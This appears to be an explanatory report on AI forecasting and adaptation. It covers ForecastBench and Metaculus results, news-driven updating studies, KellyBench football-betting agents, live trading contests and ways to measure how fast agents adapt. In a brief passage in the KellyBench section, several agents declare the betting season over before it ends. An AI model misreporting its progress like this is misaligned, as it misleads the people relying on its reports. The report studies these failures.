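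Payne's simulation had no human players, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the US and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario, and they failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

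## How well do AI forecasters keep up with world events?

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems answer the same questions about future events. Their score is usually some version of the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

If a tournament averages the score over the whole time a question is open, reacting late has a cost. Suppose a question stays open for 30 days and resolves yes. Two forecasters start at 20%, and at the end of day 10 some news justifies moving to 90%. A day at 20% scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and a day at 90% scores 0.01. One forecaster updates at once and the other five days late:

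at once: (10 × 0.64 + 20 × 0.01) ÷ 30 = 0.22

five days late: (15 × 0.64 + 15 × 0.01) ÷ 30 = 0.325

If the tournament scores only the forecasts on day 20, both forecasters get 0.01 and the score doesn't show the delay. The average can hide a delay too. A forecaster who started at 34% and also updated five days late would score about 0.22, the same as the one who started at 20% and updated immediately.

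### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions are "market questions" from Metaculus and from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on events. The other half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from databases on subjects like share prices and armed conflicts. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due.

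In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

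FRI converts Brier scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, to a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 on the index, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. In September, the columnist Tim Harford reported overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for the general public and just over 61 for ordinary language models. The top two scores correspond to a Brier score of about 0.097, and the public's to about 0.138.

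AI systems caught up first on dataset questions, which reward looking up a lot of numbers. FRI considers market questions a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI's examples, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are hardly novel geopolitical situations. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but its example is fair.

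It also objects to the human baseline, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating, while the AI systems answered later questions. FRI acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable over time, and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. The lack of updating is the larger problem for judging who keeps up better. Each forecaster answers a market question once, so ForecastBench measures how good a forecast is on a given day and provides almost no evidence of how quickly either side would have changed it.

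### Following the market price

ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. FRI had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A price already reflects other people's reactions to the news, so a system that copies it can seem well informed without understanding the news.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who simply submitted the market price would have scored about 70.9 on the market questions in August. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both seem to have added information beyond the price. FRI's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than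 the market, but that calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was newer than the price forecasters were shown.

Copying the market price is sensible when a good one exists, and the superforecasters saw the prices too. But there is no price to copy when a question has no market, such as when a company wants to know whether a particular supplier's port will close next month.

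### The Metaculus Cup

Updating forecasts matters much more in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and AI systems. Each season lasts four months. Metaculus adds about four questions a week, and sometimes more when news breaks.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. In the spring season, people had taken the top two places. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that during the summer season, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 15% chance that a bot would win it.

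Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains the rules. The site uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the correct outcome, and compares it with the average for everyone else on the same question. This difference, times 100, is the peer score. Metaculus averages it over the question's whole lifetime, and a forecast stands until its author changes it. In the example with the 30-day question, the late forecaster would lose

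100 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) × 5 ÷ 30 ≈ 25 points

to the prompt one. An entrant also scores zero for any time before their first forecast and for any question they skip, and the final ranking depends on the total. A good forecaster who goes on holiday for two weeks therefore falls behind, while a program can check every question every morning.

The AI victory is some evidence that AI forecasters can keep up with events, but the published placings don't show whether the winner reacted faster, started with better probabilities, answered more questions, or was lucky. With only about fifty questions in a season, luck could easily decide the order of the top few.

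The people who enter the Cup also aren't necessarily the best forecasters. Metaculus pays a team of professionals for a separate comparison, last run between January and April 2026. Ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus combined each group's forecasts. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025 they had been about 20 points behind. This makes the parity claim more believable, because the professionals and the bots made their forecasts in the same months. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. The comparison also scores each forecast at a single moment, so again most late reactions would go undetected.

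### How the systems work

Most AI forecasters put an ordinary chatbot model, such as GPT or Claude, inside a harness that takes it through a long research process. Cassi's harness breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material on each and filters out what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning before producing the final probability.

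Astral Codex Ten tested FutureSearch's forecasting system on whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system started three subagents (extra copies of a model that each research part of the problem) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it estimated a 7% probability and cited 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on the question's wording. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040.

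Some firms add data that general models lack. Mantic, a British company, gives its system specialised, paywalled datasets, and Preseen is trying to score the track records of news pundits to decide whom to believe. Developers can also give a system a snapshot of old data, have it forecast an event that has already happened, then change the instructions and repeat. People can't practise this way because they can't forget the outcome. A well-known danger is that information from after the supposed date leaks into the snapshot. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust papers that use such tests to claim that models beat superforecasters.

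It isn't clear how much the tools built around a model improve its forecasts. Jeffrey Liang, who built the Cup's winner, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, eleven bots used the same model with different search setups, and the differences in their scores were small enough to be due to chance.

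The clearest advantage AI forecasters have in keeping up with events is that their forecasts are cheap and fast. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from an AI costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An organisation can therefore afford to get a new AI forecast every day, or after every important headline.

### Faster research or better judgement?

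A system can keep up with events by finding the news sooner or by better understanding what it implies. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, argues that research is the larger advantage. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic in documents from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for changes to the Pope's travel schedule. The author still thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but now believes judgement matters less than it seemed, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do.

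The best available test of this idea is *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had 12 models forecast each of 230 Polymarket events at several successive dates. The events all began and ended between March and May 2026. The models could search an archive of news articles published by the date of each forecast, except in one version of the test, where they had no tools.

The table shows average Brier scores near the beginning and end of the events. Most of these questions had more than two possible answers, so Ye and colleagues sum the squared errors over all the answers, and the scores are higher than for yes-or-no questions. A forecaster that gave every answer the same probability would score about 0.77.

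| | First third of the event | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Models without tools | about 0.77 | about 0.77 |
| Models with search and other tools | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.597 | 0.438 |

Without news, the models on average did no better than treating all the answers as equally likely, and they didn't improve as the event went on. All 12 models improved when they had access to news. Their improvement from one date to the next was about ten times as large when there was a lot of new evidence as when there was little (0.071 against 0.007). The models were therefore responding to events, and access to news explains most of their skill here.

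But the market improved two and a half times as much as the models did. Some of that difference probably arises because traders can read things that aren't in the archive. How a model uses the archive also matters. All 12 models had the same tools and archive, but their average scores ranged from 0.554 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.699 for GPT-OSS-120B. Models that wrote down more of the new evidence tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74), while the number of searches was much more weakly correlated with improvement (0.31). With only 12 models, these correlations are rough, and a model that is good at picking out relevant evidence may also be better at weighing it.

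Ye and colleagues also let the models carry a notebook containing their last assessment and the evidence for it from one date to the next. The notebook cut the cost of a forecast by a median of 24% for the five commercial models, but of all 12 models, six scored better with it and six scored worse. On average, the models improved about as much over time with their old assessments as without them, so seeing their earlier views doesn't seem to have held them back much.

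*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a similar idea within a single research session. The agent keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after each search. Its forecasts were less accurate when it calculated the new probability with Bayes' rule, using the model's own estimates of how strong the evidence was, than when the model revised the probability informally.

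More searching also helps only up to a point. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), the accuracy of one trained agent's forecasts changed little over the last quarter of its research. When asked whether a price would reach $188 in a certain week, this agent put the probability at 98% after finding a reported high of $189.33. It found out only later that prices from before the question's creation didn't count. The agent had found the relevant price quickly but misunderstood what it meant for the question.

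News can make forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) attributes some such cases to models anchoring on rumours or giving too much weight to the latest story. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) includes a prompt warning the model that news coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen. Good Judgment gives a human example from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI system that relied on market prices would have shifted with them. This is a single example, chosen by the company whose forecasters got it right, but it shows why the fastest reaction isn't always the best one.

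AI forecasters may also react too little to new information. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots says that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions, but it could make a bot slow to update when something has changed. Yuan and colleagues found that small models already revised their forecasts too little after reading a relevant article.

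### How fast do forecasts move after a surprise?

None of these studies measures how many hours a system's forecasts take to become sensible after a surprise such as an unexpected coup. Ye and colleagues come closest, but they collect forecasts too infrequently. An event with 28 usable days gets five forecasts, so a model that reacts the same morning and one that needs four days can get identical scores. They also favoured dates when the market moved or a lot of news appeared, so their results don't describe an ordinary week.

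*FutureSim* (2026) replays world events from after a model's knowledge cutoff and has agents update their forecasts as events unfold. It concludes that leading agents act suboptimally, but describes their results as a lower bound because a better harness or sources could improve them.

There is also little evidence on whether AI systems keep up with geopolitics less well than with other subjects. Metaculus's comparison with professionals included geopolitical questions, but it breaks down the results by type of answer rather than by subject. The bots were slightly ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. FRI separates dataset questions from market questions, and conflicts and sport can appear in either group. The results on the 2026 Iran war, where models did better on economic effects than on political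 signals, come from one conflict and a few dozen questions.

Sudden breaks are also rare in the samples. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so their outcomes already looked nearly certain. A system can do well on those by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. The superforecasters faced similar questions, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But AI systems and superforecasters could perform equally well on average and still differ greatly, in either direction, on the few questions where the world changed abruptly.

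### Longer horizons and "what if" questions

AI forecasters' strongest results are for events within a few months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April that the ForecastBench questions resolved by then were mostly those with the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, although good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

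Decision-makers also ask conditional questions, such as how a ceasefire would affect the oil price. Astral Codex Ten, after talking to FRI staff, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The staff thought the systems had probably improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters, and FRI is working on a new test. Answers to conditional questions are hard to check, partly because only one outcome actually happens. FRI is therefore trying Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

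The usual forecasting method may fail for AI progress. Forecasters generally start from how often something has happened in the past and then adjust a little. In AI, this has led both human and AI forecasters to underestimate progress. Earlier in the summer of 2026, for example, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Some of the experts Astral Codex Ten spoke to see no special problem, because many AI forecasts depend on the same underlying trend and so would all be wrong together. Others suspect that past frequencies are a bad starting point in a field changing this fast. If they are right, forecasters could make the same mistake in any field that stops following its past patterns.

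### Profits as evidence

AI forecasters have also made money, according to their developers. FutureSearch reported a 6% gain between June and September on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, an American prediction market. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months, reportedly the sixth-best return in the site's history. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the other founder says hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy the company's forecasts.

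Profit is in one way better evidence than a tournament score that a system keeps up with events. A bettor earns money only by knowing something before the price reflects it, so a system that copies the market earns nothing. But firms with something to sell chose to report these results, and they did not include the full record of their bets. Developers who lost money have no reason to tell a journalist, so the highest reported returns will overstate what a typical system can do.

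The profits may also come from checking more markets than a person can. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a skilled person might need several hours to find one mispriced market and work out a bet, while an AI system can go through hundreds of markets a week. Many of those markets are small and get little attention, so profiting from them doesn't require better judgement than the best people have. The Preseen founder didn't expect to repeat his success, because there is only so much easy money on Kalshi and his system had already taken it. His firm's entry also missed the top five in the summer Cup, where everyone answers the same questions, so there are no neglected ones to find.

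## Can agents make good decisions through a long period of change?

KellyBench, the football-betting test that Grady and colleagues published in April 2026, has agents bet through the whole 2023–24 English Premier League season, with results arriving match by match. A forecasting tournament scores probabilities, but these agents must also decide how much money to risk, and a bad bet in September leaves them less to bet with in October.

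### A season of betting

The agent starts with a bankroll of £220 and goes through the same cycle on each of 120 matchdays:

1. It sees the day's matches and the bookmakers' closing odds, the last ones before kick-off.
2. It can write and run programs to analyse its data and improve its predictions.
3. It bets on a home win, a draw, an away win, more than 2.5 goals or fewer than 2.5 goals. It must place at least one bet, but a penny is enough.
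4. The test settles the bets using the real results.
5. The agent receives the results and player statistics from the matches just played.

The data include match results since 1993, bookmakers' odds since 2002, and player statistics from the major European leagues since 2008. The agent has no internet access, but it may remember the season from its training. GPT-5.4 recalled in its reasoning that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but it still followed its statistical model because the instructions allow only bets based on explicit rules. Grady and colleagues found no sign that agents used such memories, and any such use would have raised the agents' profits.

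The reward for each matchday is the natural logarithm of the new bankroll divided by the old one. Falling from £200 to £100 gives a reward of −0.69, which is cancelled out by the +0.69 for climbing back to £200. Losing everything gives a reward of negative infinity, so staking the whole bankroll is never worthwhile unless the bet is certain to win.

### How much to stake

The way to maximise this reward over many bets is a formula that John Kelly published in 1956:

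share of bankroll to stake = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) ÷ *r*

Here *p* is the probability of winning and *r* is the profit on each £1 staked if the bet wins. At even odds, *r* is 1, so a bettor with a 55% chance of winning should stake 0.55 − 0.45, or 10% of the bankroll.

The formula requires the true probability, so a bettor using an outdated estimate can lose money. Suppose the bettor stakes 10% of the bankroll on each of 120 bets. If the chance of winning is still 55%, they will typically win 66 bets, and the bankroll will grow by about 82% (1.1⁶⁶ × 0.9⁵⁴ = 1.82). If the chance has slipped to 50%, they will typically win 60, and the bankroll will shrink by about 45%. It shrinks even though each bet is fair, because a win followed by a loss leaves 99% of the money (1.1 × 0.9).

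This kind of slip is slow to detect from wins and losses alone. By the method used earlier for border clashes, it would take about 600 bets on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the chance of winning had fallen from 55% to 50%. One protection is to bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake, as Bill Benter did when he used a computer model to bet on Hong Kong horse races. With a quarter of the Kelly stake, the typical bettor in the example gains 30% if the estimate is right and loses only 4% if it is outdated.

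Betting only a fraction of the stake the formula gives can still risk too much if the estimated probability is very wrong. On the first matchday, a statistical model built by Claude Opus 4.6 gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions. The odds would have paid £7 profit per £1, which implies a chance of 12.5% at most. At 40.1%, the formula gives a stake of 31.5% of the bankroll, and a quarter of that is £17. At 12.5%, the stake would have been zero. The agent bet the £17, lost it, and lost another £11 on the same match.

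### Results

Grady and colleagues ran five models through the season five times each:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Strategy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 8.8% |
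| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 12.7% |

Every model lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. Luck mattered a great deal even in those. GPT-5.4's best run staked 8% of its bankroll each time and lost ten bets in a row in the spring. Then an £8.64 bet at odds of 10 on the match between Arsenal and Aston Villa returned £86.40. If that bet had lost and all later bets had turned out as they did, the run would have finished about 28% down instead of 34% up.

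The strategy score depends less on luck. People who had worked at quantitative betting funds helped write its 52-point rubric, which covers, for example, whether the agent estimates how each team's strength changes and whether it treats newly promoted teams differently. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 26.5%.

Claude's average returns were lower when it was given more than 30 research papers, both in the original harness and in Anthropic's own Claude Code harness, though each version had only three runs. The agent read a summary of the research but didn't read all the papers thoroughly. The main change was that it more often used a well-known method from 1997 that is now considered outdated. When Grady and colleagues gave it the rubric, its strategy score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs was 0.7%. Claude could evidently carry out many of the experts' ideas once it had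 them, but not all of those ideas concern adaptation, and three runs are too few to show that they caused the smaller loss.

### How the agents responded to new results

An agent in KellyBench can adapt by refitting its statistical model to newer matches or by changing its method when the old one does badly. Grady and colleagues found that agents did too little of both.

The paper is inconsistent about how many runs never retrained their model. One table shows seven, while the text says most runs never did. The descriptions of individual runs fit the text better, because they include at least eight that didn't retrain: four Gemini runs, three Claude runs that used the same procedure from start to finish, and at least one Kimi run that relied on a model frozen before the season.

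Agents changed their methods less often, and some of the clearest failures came from agents that had identified the problem. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three reports criticising its own performance. It correctly noted that it overestimated home advantage and assumed a fixed 25% chance of a draw, but never fixed either error.

Newly promoted teams caused similar trouble. Luton had last played in the top division in 1992, before the agent's match records begin. On the first matchday of another GLM-5 run, the agent realised that the large profits its model predicted from betting on Luton were an illusion, and set its program to skip Luton's matches. But it kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, which had also just been promoted. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general way of handling promoted teams.

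Agents also had some successes. After the loss on Burnley, Claude worked out that its model relied too heavily on how often home teams win, so it built a new one that started from the bookmakers' odds and adjusted them cautiously. The bankroll fell to £135 but recovered to £219, almost exactly where it had begun. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent found that its predictions were slightly worse than the market's and placed penny bets on 60% of matchdays. This earned nothing, but it was sensible because the agent had no advantage over the market.

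Frequent change could also be harmful. Another GPT-5.4 run tracked four betting rules and switched to whichever had earned the most so far. It lost 32.9%, the worst of that model's five runs. With so few bets, a rule can easily lead the others by luck.

### Were the losses due to slow adaptation?

Most bettors lose to bookmakers even when nothing has changed, because the odds include a margin. For Burnley against Manchester City, the implied chances of a home win, a draw and an away win were 12.5%, 18.2% and 75.2%, which add up to 105.9%. Across KellyBench the margin is about 5.3%, so a bettor who knows nothing loses around 5% of each stake on average. GPT-5.4 placed an average of 115 bets per run, and the same number of random bets, each 1.4% of the bankroll, would also lose about 8% of the bankroll.

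The margin greatly reduces even a skilled bettor's gains. In the earlier example, a 5.3% margin would cut the typical gain from 82% to about 14%, with the stake adjusted to the worse odds. Closing odds are also unusually hard to beat because they can reflect late news that the agents never receive, such as an injury. An agent could therefore adapt well and still lose money.

Grady and colleagues also compared the agents' predictions with the odds using log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome), where lower is better. On the bets they placed, GPT-5.4 and Claude each had a log loss 0.016 higher than the market's, and Kimi's was 0.080 higher. Poor predictions therefore contributed to the losses, but agents bet where they disagree with the market most, so these matches will include many of their worst errors. These figures don't show that the predictions were out of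 date, and the 40.1% for Burnley was wrong even before the season's first match. Grady and colleagues argue that the market's advantage over an unchanged model grew during the season, but the figures cover the whole season, so they can't confirm this.

Some agents also lost money through simple mistakes in using the software. Kimi wrote a correct Kelly function for sizing bets but never managed to use it. In one run, a garbled command staked 98% of the agent's bankroll on Burnley against Luton. In eight of the 25 runs, an agent declared the season over before it had ended.

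Comparing runs gives better evidence of an adaptation problem. Runs that Grady and colleagues classed as fully adaptive lost an average of 11.1%, partly adaptive runs lost 49.6%, and static runs lost 70.0%. But GPT-5.4 and Claude were better at most parts of the task and also adapted more, so adaptation may not explain the difference. Comparing runs of the same model avoids this problem, but the results conflict. The one Gemini run that retrained daily gained 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. Claude's most profitable run never adapted. Its test on past seasons showed a return of 9,858% because the model had already seen the answers, but the run's stakes were small.

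The strongest evidence is how agents used the information they had. GLM-5's reports show that it had noticed its errors, so neither the bookmakers' margin nor a lack of data explains its failure to correct them.

An agent could also have learned something useful quickly by counting goals instead of only draws. The season averaged 3.28 goals per match, up from a historical 2.67, and had 82 draws instead of the usual 97. An agent that only counted draws would need about 700 matches on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that draws had become rarer, and a season has 380. If goals follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, counting them would give equally strong evidence of a rise in scoring after about 46 matches, or five rounds. More goals generally mean fewer draws. As with the border clashes, the real delays would be longer, because the agent wouldn't know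 the new rate in advance. The bookmakers could count goals too, so noticing the change might only have saved an agent from bad bets on draws.

### The comparison with people

The human comparison consists of two people, who each had a week to build a model. One had two years' experience building football models, and their strategy gained 5.1% and scored 73.1% on the rubric. The other was an AI researcher who had never worked on betting, and their strategy lost 4.3%.

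Both did better than any AI model did on average, but three individual AI runs beat the specialist. The specialist's strategy also placed only 39 bets, and by its own probabilities it had a 38% chance of losing money. Grady and colleagues conclude that models systematically underperform humans, but two people and one season are limited evidence for that. They also write at one point that the outdated 1997 method beat every AI model, but it lost 15.4%, more than GPT-5.4 or Claude lost on average.

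The specialist's account shows how hard the task is. Of about 260 statistical features designed for the model, fewer than ten were in the final version, and several had worked for a few seasons before failing. Grady and colleagues describe how the two people built their models but not how they responded during the season, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether people adapt faster.

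The models tested in KellyBench are also no longer the strongest. GPT-6 Astra did far better than Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3. KellyBench's results are a weak guide to how Astra would do, though a model that explores puzzle games better won't necessarily bet better. Repeating the test is expensive, at about $2,000 for a run with a model like GPT-5.4.

### Trading at live prices

Testing a model in live markets removes the risk that the results were in its training data. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that live trading competitions between models have become more common but tend to be short, perhaps because the models mostly lose money.

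*Prediction Arena* (2026) is one of the closest live counterparts to KellyBench. Its models traded real money on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket over 57 days, from January to March 2026. On Kalshi they all had access to the same 29 markets, so differences in results came more from prediction than from finding neglected markets. The main group of models began trading on Polymarket in February and lost an average of 1.1% there, less than on Kalshi. This average includes the models that lost money, unlike the profits that forecasting firms choose to announce.

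Shorter contests have produced more dramatic results. In the first season of Alpha Arena, a trading tournament run by the lab nof1, final balances ranged from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for GPT-5, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The next season lasted two weeks. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that the winner, Grok 4.20, gained 12% on average and made money in all four of its competitions.

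The same model did badly in an early version of KellyBench. Two of its three runs got stuck declaring the season over, and the third went bankrupt. The tasks and software were different, so the model may have suited Alpha Arena better. But chance could also produce a record like Grok's. If each competition were a coin toss, a model would have a one in 16 chance of winning all four, and the chance that at least one of six models did so would be about one in three. A rising market could make this more likely by lifting all four results together.

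Much larger groups of agents have done no better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents, all based on the model Qwen3-235B, that traded users' real money in 12 cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March. It also covers a later system that ran from June to August, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. The later one lost money and did worse than a matched benchmark of ordinary individual traders. Users set up the agents and could give them strategies to follow, so some of the bad decisions may have been the users' own.

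## How can an evaluation measure the speed of adaptation?

Betting profits, as in KellyBench, are a poor measure of how quickly an agent adapts. Before language-model agents existed, researchers were already working on more direct measures, mostly with programs that play games.

### DARPA's novelty programme

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the SAIL-ON programme to develop AI systems that can handle situations nobody prepared them for. The programme's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), uses "novelty" to mean situations that violate a stated or unstated assumption about agents, the environment or their interactions. One example is a poker game in which sevens suddenly become wild. AGNI's read-only directories would also qualify.

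DARPA objected that researchers often tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves. Its SAIL-ON program therefore had some teams write software that generated changes in a game or another domain, other teams build the agents, and a government team check the results. Slides titled *OpenMIND*, by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, who built one of the agents, report that developers saw only a few sample changes and that the evaluation used different ones.

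In one domain, Monopoly, a trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents. A change began in one of the games and lasted through the rest. DARPA wanted results as a function of the number of examples since the change, such as the number of poker hands since sevens became wild. It also wanted separate scores for identifying a change and for responding to it.

A 2024 review by Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, distinguishes the abilities to detect a change, characterise it and adapt to it. In the poker game, a player detects the change by noticing that hands that should lose are winning, characterises it by working out that sevens are wild, and adapts by betting differently. The review argues that a fully developed system should handle changes better the more of them it meets, as an immune system does. An evaluator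 could check this by comparing recovery after the first change with recovery after later ones.

An agent that is good at detecting changes doesn't always perform well after them. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that, on one group of hard changes, a Monopoly agent scored 48% for detection, against 24% for the best rival, but won only 29% of its games, against 43% for the best rival. On another group, it scored 32% for detection and won 78% of its games, slightly more than the 76% it won when nothing had changed.

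People can also adapt without noticing that anything has changed. *NovPhy* (2023) applied SAIL-ON's measures to Angry Birds, a game where the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs. One change strengthened an updraft, so the player had to aim slightly differently. How well people coped was unrelated to whether they reported a change. A test that scores only detection would therefore fail some people who had adapted.

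### Two agents and several measures

Suppose agents A and B both score 80 out of 100 on a series of similar tasks, and then the environment changes. On the next four tasks, A scores 40, 60, 75 and 80, and B scores 60, 65, 68 and 70. There are several reasonable ways to decide which adapted faster.

The simplest measure is the first score after the change, which mostly reflects how much damage the agent avoids before it has time to learn. Another is recovery time, counted here in tasks. Total loss adds up the shortfall on every task, so agent A's loss over four tasks is 40 + 20 + 5 + 0 = 65. The last row of the table assumes that both agents hold their fourth score until the tenth task.

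| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First score after the change | 40 | 60 |
| Tasks needed to get back to 80 | 4 | Never |
| Tasks needed to get back to 64 | 3 | 2 |
| Total loss over four tasks | 65 | 57 |
| Total loss over ten tasks | 65 | 117 |

B looks better on the first score and over four tasks, but A is ahead by the fifth task and far ahead by the tenth. The result also depends on the recovery level. Only A recovers if the evaluator requires a return to 80, but B recovers first if 80% of the old score is enough. An evaluator who sets the recovery level or the number of tasks after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner. Because B never returns to 80, its total loss until recovery to that level is undefined, so the test needs a fixed number of tasks. It is also best to publish the whole sequence of scores.

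The length of the test has a similar effect on *NovPhy*'s main measure, the average pass rate over all tasks after the change. An agent that fails the first four tasks and passes every later one scores 0 if the test stops there, but 0.9 if it continues to 40. (*NovPhy* also reports the pass rate on the last few tasks, which ignores speed altogether.)

None of these measures separates slow adaptation from a job that has become harder. Regret does this by comparing the agent with one that knows about the change from the start:

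regret = total score of the informed agent − total score of the uninformed agent

An evaluator can approximate the informed agent by giving the same model a note that describes the change, as Singh and colleagues did in AGNI. Suppose B scores 70 on every task even with the note. B's regret over four tasks is then 10 + 5 + 2 + 0 = 17, and it stays at 17 if B keeps scoring 70. If A scores 80 with the note, its regret is 65. By this measure B adapted faster, and its remaining shortfall relative to A comes from being less capable in the new conditions. A is still the better choice for someone with ten tasks to complete.

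However, a note doesn't give an agent perfect knowledge. In SWE-Shift, notices helped agents very little. If an agent does badly even when told about a change, its regret will be small however poorly it adapts. Researchers therefore need to publish an agent's regret together with its scores with and without the note.

Regret can also show when an agent misses a chance to do better. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents small grid worlds in which the rules change, and it distinguishes changes that make the best solution longer, make it shorter or leave its length the same. In one change that makes it shorter, a locked door becomes unlocked. An agent that doesn't explore may keep fetching a key it no longer needs. It still reaches the goal in the usual number of steps, so its performance doesn't drop and there is no recovery to measure. But an agent that knew about the change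 would go straight to the door, so if the score depends on the number of steps, the first agent has regret. Regret also works in an environment that keeps changing, where the next change may come before the agent has recovered from the last.

The unit matters for all these measures, as it does for ARC-AGI-3's action counts. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis using the same grid worlds, counts interactions with the task separately from rounds of computation.

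### What a sound test needs

An evaluation first needs an otherwise identical run without the change. Suppose an agent's average falls from 80 on the first ten tasks to 60 on the next ten, with a change in between. If the same agent falls to 70 on the same tasks without the change, only 10 of the 20 points are due to the change. The other 10 may be due to harder later tasks or to old material filling up the agent's input. Regret can be measured against a third run, in which the agent learns of the change from a note.

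Evaluators also have to prove that the changed task is still solvable. AGNI did this with a new reference solution for each task. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* describes a similar check for ReScopeBench. The researchers replayed their solutions to the whole series of tasks in order, with the changes included, and confirmed that an agent could discover each change and correct for it within its budget.

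A solvable task can still contain a change that the agent can't detect. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) gives the example of an object that looks the same as before and is out of the player's reach. This is why *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) measures delay from the first moment the change is observable. If a folder moves after the sixth task but no task uses it until the ninth, an agent that notices the move on the ninth hasn't been slow.

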